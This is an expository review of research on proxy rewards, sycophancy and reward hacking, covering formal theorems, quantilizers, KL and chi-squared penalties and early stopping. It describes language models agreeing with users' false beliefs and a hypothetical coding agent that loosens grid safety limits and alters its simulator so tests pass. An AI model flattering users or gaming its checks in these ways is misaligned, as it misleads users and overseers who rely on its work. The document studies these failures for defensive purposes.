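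Sycophancy has persisted in newer models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that simple statements of opinion led models to agree with false beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time across seven model families. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering and agreeable.

How much of this comes from human comparisons is less clear than it first seemed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with users is often correct, since users are often right. They used a language model to grade answers in three collections of human choices, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had studied (HH-RLHF in the table). The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more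 agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Gap when the user makes a valid factual claim | Gap when the user makes an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

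In two of the collections, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. It is the clearest case of people rewarding answers that wrongly agreed with them. Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, and its raters slightly favoured answers that did not agree with invalid claims. The preference for agreement therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developers ask them to judge.

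A model can learn the wrong goal even when raters choose correctly, which is called goal misgeneralization. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most users in a dataset make valid claims, a model may learn to associate reward with agreement in general, and then agree with users who are wrong.

The problem also has sources other than human choices. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. Automatic judges can also contribute. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony, inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher than with instructions that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and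 sometimes lowered it.

### Where the goblins came from

A reward can also favour something nobody had thought about. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that began to show after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The model had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed until GPT-5.4, when the creatures became much more common.

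ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

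OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some of the model's answers then became examples for later training, which made the habit stronger. Searching the examples used for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many with goblins and gremlins, and also a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

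OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them. The investigation was possible because "goblin" is an easy word to count. Misplaced agreement is harder to find because someone has to work out whether the user was right.

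## Proofs about when a proxy must fail, from 2020

Gao and colleagues measured how far they could optimize particular language models before the answers got worse. Other researchers have tried to prove, for any system, when optimizing a proxy must do harm. Each line of proof starts from a different weakness in the proxy: it leaves out something people value, ranks two policies in the wrong order, or carries too little information about what its designers want.

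### Attributes the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe a state of the world by L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. A robot maximizes the proxy it is given, which depends on only some of the L attributes and rises with each of those.

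Their example is a feed that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the feed starts with high diversity and well-being but low revenue.

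| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, both the proxy and utility rise. By the end, raising the proxy from 14 to 14.1 costs almost 2 points of utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose diversity were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then raise the proxy by using the freed resources to increase revenue, so the original state did not maximize the proxy. The worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model still did as much of the unmeasured task as he or she was willing to do for free, but this robot does as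 little as possible.

Their second theorem is that the loss has no limit if, for every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is *compact*. Loosely, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than u. The condition holds, for instance, when U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, C never becomes too flat, and each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it takes.

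For any utility level u, however low, compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u. The robot can beat that score by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise the proxy score, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough. Every state with a higher score has utility below u, so a robot that optimizes the proxy completely must end up below u. Without compactness, this result does not hold for some proxies.

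A NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) roughly restates the theorem: an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. The result sounds less surprising in this form, but it still takes a proof to show that every incomplete proxy leads to such a region.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. Neth considers a world with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the proxy is happiness alone. The robot ends with x = 4.25 and y = 0. If it started at 3 and 3, utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started at 2 and 2, utility has risen from 4 to 4.25, because beauty could fall no further than 0. If the minimum for beauty were −10, utility would end at −5.7. Compactness holds in all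 these cases, so we can't use it to predict whether a robot will leave things worse than it found them.

Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we convert x + y to a scale between 0 and 1 without changing how the states are ranked. The robot does the same harm as before, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that a robot that settles in a final state leaves things worse than they were at the start. The condition holds if the robot starts at 3 and 3, since the best possible world without beauty is worth only 4.25, but fails if it starts at 2 and 2. The condition comes close to assuming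 the conclusion, but designers can at least examine it, for example by asking whether any amount of revenue would make up for a feed with no diversity.

These theorems concern where optimization ends up, and a designer can't use them to predict how long the proxy will be useful before it starts to do harm.

### Holding things fixed and changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse remedies, assuming that U and C are smooth and have suitable curvature. The simplest is for the robot to keep every attribute that the proxy omits at its current value. If the proxy correctly values the other attributes, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But the robot would have to protect many attributes that nobody has told it about.

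Another remedy is for a person to check the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot can be wasteful. Between two checks, it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as the proxy requires.

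With an efficient robot, the person should include the attributes that give the most utility for the resources they take. They call this ratio an attribute's *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = (extra utility per unit of the attribute) / (extra resources per unit of the attribute)

In the feed, one more unit of any attribute adds 1 to utility, and a small increase in an attribute with value s uses resources at a rate of 2s, so the attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was initially the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are all 1/10, and no choice of two attributes guarantees further improvement. The person has to notice this in time, so the robot must not change the world too quickly between checks.

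Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest fixed, the process converges to the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and true utility, even though they used a proxy because they couldn't. A more modest plan is to optimize the best available proxy and stop when true utility starts to fall. People then need to know only whether utility is rising or falling, but that may be hard to tell if the effects of optimization are delayed or if utility also changes for other reasons.

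### Two policies in the wrong order

The results so far depend on attributes competing for resources. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) does not assume this. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

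Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

But even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half of the time, earns 0.5 on both measures. Always cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although it is worth less to the owner.

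This happens because expected return is linear in the visit counts. For example, if an agent has one state, three actions and γ = 0.9, its discounted visit counts always add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The true reward gives the actions 1, 1 and 0 points, and the proxy gives them 1, 0.5 and 0.

| | Visits to action 1 | Visits to action 2 | Visits to action 3 | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
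| Policy A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Policy B | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 7.5 |

Going from A to B changes the visits to the first two actions by +1 and −1.5, and the third action takes up the remaining half visit. The changes in return are

proxy: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = +0.25

true: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1.5) = −0.5

Raising the proxy can lower the true return even if the agent considers only policies very close to A. Policy A takes every action some of the time, so the agent can also make a change one hundredth as large, which raises the proxy by 0.0025 and lowers the true return by 0.005. Whenever two rewards rank policies differently and neither gives all policies the same return, some small change of this kind raises one return and lowers the other.

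Skalse and colleagues prove this for any finite environment. Suppose a set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning roughly that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. Then a proxy is unhackable on the set only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, the set of policies that come within any fixed distance of the best return, and the set of policies that act almost deterministically. A designer therefore can't avoid the problem by assuming that training will find a good policy.

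### The escape for finite sets, and a correction

The theorem does not apply if the agent can only choose from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues argue that every true reward then has a different proxy that is unhackable and does not treat all policies alike. They find one by gradually turning the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. When two policies first become equal during this change, no ranking has been reversed yet, so the reward at that point is such a proxy.

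*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to this theorem the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The simplest exception is a list of two policies. Any proxy ranks them correctly, reverses them or scores them equally, so no proxy is both unhackable and interesting. When the condition holds, there is a path from the true reward to its negative that never scores all the policies equally, and the original argument works.

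The corrected theorem is still of limited use to a designer because it guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, which may not be the one the designer wrote. Skalse and colleagues also worked through an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. A simplified reward could give two of the policies equal value, but any simplified reward that gave three of them equal value did the same for all four.

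### Errors in a model of the world

An agent with the right reward can also be wrong about what its actions will do. Many agents plan with a *world model*, which predicts how each action will change the state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a pair of world models *exploitable* if policy A ranks above policy B under one model and below it under the other.

Expected return is not linear in the world model, so the earlier proof doesn't apply. The new proof compares the directions in which small changes to the policy raise the return fastest under each model. If these directions differ at some policy, the agent can make a small change that raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other. If they match everywhere, the two models rank all policies the same way. So on any set of policies that contains an open set, two world models are exploitable unless they rank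 every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same argument gives the theorem about rewards as a special case.

Limiting the policies to a finite list does not guarantee that some pair of world models will be unexploitable and rank the policies differently. The paper gives a task with three policies for which no such pair exists. This example is harmless, however, because every world model ranks the three policies correctly.

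### Why a reversal need not be likely or large

In the example with three actions, the proxy is hackable, but an agent that maximizes it always takes action 1, which gives the highest possible return of 10 under both rewards. Training would be unlikely to go from policy A to policy B, because the quickest way to raise the proxy from A is to take action 1 in place of action 3, which raises the true return by the same amount.

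Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a robot as hackable if it could solve climate change while scoring badly at washing dishes, although no robot will discover this while learning to wash dishes. They worry more about simple behaviour that scores low on the proxy and high on the true reward. An agent might find such behaviour early, leading designers to trust the proxy before further training made things worse. Experiments can measure how often this happens. In one set, Pan and colleagues found a reversal with five of nine proxies.

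A reversal may also be too small to matter. If a proxy differs from the true reward by at most 0.01 points per step and γ = 0.9, the proxy and true returns of any policy differ by at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can then lower the true return by at most 0.2.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a similar limit for errors in a world model. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions for any state and action, measured as the amount of probability it assigns to the wrong next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, two models can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions if

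1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

Suppose δ = 0.001. With γ = 0.9, the exact version of the bound limits such a reversal to 0.09 out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 9 out of a maximum return of 100. The possible reversal is about a hundred times as large when the agent looks ten times as far ahead.

Small errors in a reward can also build up over time. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward M for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. A proxy also gives a small reward for an *instrumental* goal, which is useful only because it leads to the real one. By staying at the instrumental goal, the agent can earn an average of M/20 per time step. If M is 100 and each visit to the real goal takes 1,000 time steps, going there earns only 0.1 per time step, while staying earns 5. The agent never goes on to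 the real goal because it can keep collecting the small, mistaken reward.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". The claim about hackability follows from their theorem, but the claim about safety would also require evidence that training is likely to find the reversals and that the damage would be serious. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy before deploying it, and this advice doesn't depend on the safety claim.

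### How much a safe objective must convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designers' wishes a proxy needs before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

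They compare this agent with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the expected true reward when a capable agent maximizes a reward function chosen without such information. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to suit the arbitrary preferences of an untrained network. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be far lower, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between the two.

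They measure how much the designers have conveyed as the *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. This can't exceed the length in bits of the message the designers send. For example, a choice between two given outputs carries at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons carry at most 300,000 bits.

Let p be the *attainability* of the easiest outcome to reach. This is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let b be the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's expected true reward is at least v, then

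mutual information ≥ (1/p) × D(v, b)

D(v, b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probability v and b, respectively. With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a thousand, the proxy must carry at least 2,300 bits about the true reward, or a perfect optimizer falls below the threshold.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group. The designers don't know which, so their proxy has to pick out a good outcome in every group. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information per group. Rewards in different groups are unrelated, so information about one group doesn't help with the others.

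Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep the code passing. Designers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but there may be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and designers might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

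This estimate is much less secure than the theorem. The number of bits needed to find a good outcome depends on how rare good outcomes are, and may be far smaller than the number needed to describe one completely. If one outcome in a billion is good, picking out a good one takes about 30 bits. With the earlier values of v and b, even an attainability of one in a million requires 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Reaching terabytes for each outcome would require good outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare.

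### Limited capability, and what the theorem assumes

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful to a limited agent. They start from the best uninformed policies and give the agent a penalty for moving away from them:

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the uninformed choice

A larger λ means stronger optimization. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy that carries at most that many bits and a value of λ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. This result is called *Goldilocks' Law*.

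Suppose two policies look equally good in advance, but one will turn out to be worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. A proxy that slightly favours the better one might lead the agent to choose it 55% of the time, which gives 0.51. The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be as small as this one. It also doesn't give the designers a way to find the right λ.

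Marklund and colleagues predict catastrophe for an agent that maximizes its proxy exactly, over every possible policy. Developers usually stop training much earlier and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a system is not explicitly optimizing its objective, and leave open when it would be safe. Their theorem doesn't show how close to perfect an optimizer must be to become dangerous.

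The assumptions about what designers and agents know beforehand matter just as much. In the main theorem, the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because outcomes in the same group will tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent may rarely be able to produce one exact history of the grid, but it could nearly always produce some history in which the grid keeps running. If all such histories had the same reward, p would be close to 1 and the theorem would require only two or three bits.

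The theorem also assumes that the true reward reveals nothing about which outcomes the agent can reach, and that the designers fix the proxy without further knowledge of the environment. In practice, developers watch what a system does and revise its objective. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn human preferences as a possible remedy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly proposed changing the proxy over time.

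Objectives that score actions directly are exempt from the theorem. The clearest example is training a system to imitate people, which includes the next-word prediction that language models start with. The claim in the paper's abstract that its results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines" is therefore too broad. Human ratings are harder to classify, because a rater may judge the wording of an answer, which is an action, or check whether the advice worked, which is an outcome. An exempt objective can still be unsafe. Gao and colleagues' reward models scored only the text of answers, and optimizing against them still made the answers worse. Scoring actions also has a drawback, because designers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they can't demonstrate the steps.

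## Limiting how hard a proxy is optimized

Most of these proofs concern agents that pursue a proxy as far as they can. Marklund and colleagues' result for weaker agents suggests limiting how far an agent pursues the proxy, and researchers have proposed several rules for this since about 2015. Most of these rules start from a *reference policy*, a way of acting that people already tolerate, and restrict how far the trained system may depart from it. The reference might be a person's habits or a language model that has only learned to imitate good answers.

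### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the trusted distribution.

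Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a and P(a) the quantilizer's. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so P(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, then

expected harm = Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

Suppose a person would take some disastrous action once in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000, and only if the action ranks in the top 1%. If that action ranked first, an agent that maximized the same utility would take it every time. The quantilizer's limit holds even if the designers don't know which action is disastrous. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

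Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive and costs people k on average, then

true reward ≥ average proxy in the best fraction − k/q

Suppose k = 0.5, and the proxy averages 10 over everything people do, 20 over their best 10% of actions and 24 over their best 1%. Imitating people guarantees 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, choosing from the best 10% guarantees 20 − 0.5/0.1 = 15, and choosing from the best 1% guarantees 24 − 0.5/0.01 = −26. Choosing from a smaller fraction raises the guarantee only while the proxy's average rises by more than the possible harm.

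The guarantee can fail when actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. If half of people's actions do 100 points of hidden good and the other half do 100 points of hidden harm, the two cancel out on average, but a quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. Carey proves that when hidden good and harm can both be arbitrarily large, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

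Quantilizers also limit risk less well when decisions are repeated. Suppose a disaster requires three rare actions in a row, and people take each one once in a thousand decisions. People would then cause the disaster once in a billion attempts. If all three actions rank in the top 1%, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% takes each one a tenth of the time and causes the disaster once in a thousand attempts, which is a million times as often. Quantilizing whole plans instead of single actions would limit the increase to a factor of a hundred, as for a single decision, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

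Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on a proxy. In one task, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned, and an agent trained on the proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat agents trained on the proxy in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions for the theorem's guarantee. The trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem, but there is still little evidence that quantilizers work better than imitation in practice.

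### When a KL penalty is not enough

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a penalty on KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues found acted much like stopping training early. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, from its trusted distribution. But another policy with the same divergence could choose the one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time. KL divergence uses the logarithms of probability ratios, so making a very rare action common increases it relatively little.

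*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this matters. It models an answer's proxy score as the answer's true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

A policy that gives answers with errors above t a fraction 10/t of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, adds roughly 10 points or more to the average score. The table shows the policy's KL divergence for two kinds of error.

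| t | How often the policy gives such answers | KL divergence if the starting chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if the starting chance is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get its 10 points with almost no divergence by very rarely giving vastly overrated answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is no better in the limit than the starting model. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

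The penalty works when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The true value then rises without limit as the penalty shrinks, unless the true value has an upper limit. For example, if the errors and the true value both follow normal distributions with variance 1, the best policy under a penalty of strength λ raises the proxy by 2/λ and the true value by 1/λ, so weakening the penalty always raises the true value.

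The negative result shows that bad policies exist but leaves open whether training finds them. To see whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The highest score they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot, but the chatbot was so unlikely to write that sequence that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02. A better search might find worse cases, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

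Errors that have light tails and are independent of the true value could not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on the true value. In an example adapted from theirs, the true value is normally distributed with variance 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for answers with true values between −1 and 1 it adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4. Answers that score at least 1 have an average true value of 0.74. Those that score at least 4 have an average of only 0.32, because nearly all of them are middling answers with a large positive error. Strong selection can therefore do harm even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality.

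In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They show that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Maier and colleagues argue from such results that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, since nobody can show that the gap meets the conditions for a better outcome. The measured tails weaken this argument somewhat, but the evidence of dependence supports it.

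Designers can remove heavy tails by clipping the reward, so that no score goes beyond a fixed limit. This works poorly when the extreme scores reflect real outcomes. A stock-trading program with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss past the limit, however large.

### Staying where the proxy was reliable

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', under which nearly every proxy is hackable. In Pan and colleagues' motorway task, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy only while the automated cars drive much as people do.

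They limit optimization with the *chi-squared divergence* between visit counts, scaled so that each policy's counts add up to 1:

χ² = Σ (policy's share of visits)² / (reference policy's share) − 1

χ² divergence squares the share, so it penalizes rare actions much more than KL divergence does. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a χ² divergence of 99. The policy that takes the one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time has the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, but its χ² divergence is about 145,000.

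If we measure the gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Suppose the reference policy splits its time evenly between two kinds of situation, with proxy rewards of 1 and −1, and r = 0.8. A new policy spends 80% of its time in the better kind. Its proxy gain is 0.6 and its χ² is 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 − 1 = 0.36. The true reward must therefore rise by at least (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.3 standard deviations. A designer who knows r can check whether the bound is positive without measuring the new policy's true reward. However, the bound may never become positive, and it gives no guarantee for a policy that enters situations the reference policy never entered.

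Language-model training usually penalizes changes in the probabilities of *actions*. For a single answer this is equivalent to penalizing changes in visit counts, but over a long run small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's actions, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in every environment. They expect the difference to matter for language models trained as agents over many steps.

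They tested the penalties on five tasks. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
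| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |
| Tomato garden | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy every time. Penalizing visit counts instead of actions made more difference than the choice between KL and χ². On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited did best, at −10.2. For the chatbot, the χ² penalty had only a small advantage. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues found using the true reward. A designer who can't see the true reward has to choose the strength some other way, but the χ² penalty on visit counts also worked over a wider range of strengths.

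### Stopping where the path turns

The true reward can rise and then fall during training because of the shape of the set of possible visit counts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats the proxy and the true reward as directions in the space of visit counts, and measures how different they are by the angle between them. Training first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle is below 90°. But the achievable visit counts form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and the policy eventually reaches one of those faces. Training then continues along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and moving in that direction may lower the true reward.

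For example, a robot spends 3 steps in a workshop and 8 in a hall, and at each step it can sweep or stand still. Each step of sweeping earns 1 point on the proxy. Its true value is 1 point in the workshop but −0.2 in the hall, where sweeping wears out the floor. The robot begins by choosing at random.

| Stage | Sweeping in the workshop | Sweeping in the hall | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
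| Random choices | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| Path meets the face | 3 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Best for the proxy | 3 | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |

The robot increases its sweeping equally in both rooms until it is sweeping at every step in the workshop. After that, it can raise the proxy only by sweeping more in the hall.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should end as soon as

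proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

In the example, the proxy's arrow has a length of √2 = 1.41 and the angle is 56°, so the threshold is 0.83 × 1.41 = 1.18. The proxy reward rises by 1.41 per unit of distance at first but by only 1 along the face, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the robot at the face with a true reward of 1.9. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40° would set the threshold at 0.91 and let training continue until the true reward fell to 1.4.

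Karwowski and colleagues drew pairs of rewards at random in small simulated environments of varying size and type. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimized harder. Designers don't choose proxies at random, so this figure isn't an estimate for real projects, but it shows that the pattern can occur without rewards designed to produce it.

With a correct bound on the angle, their rule prevented every decline, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle. If sweeping the hall earned 0.2 points instead of losing 0.2, stopping at the face would leave the robot with 4.1 points when it could have had 4.6. The rule tended to give up less when the angle was smaller. It also needs visit counts, which are hard to estimate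 in large environments, and an estimate of the angle, which might come from experts judging some of the behaviour directly.

### Disagreement between graders, and side effects

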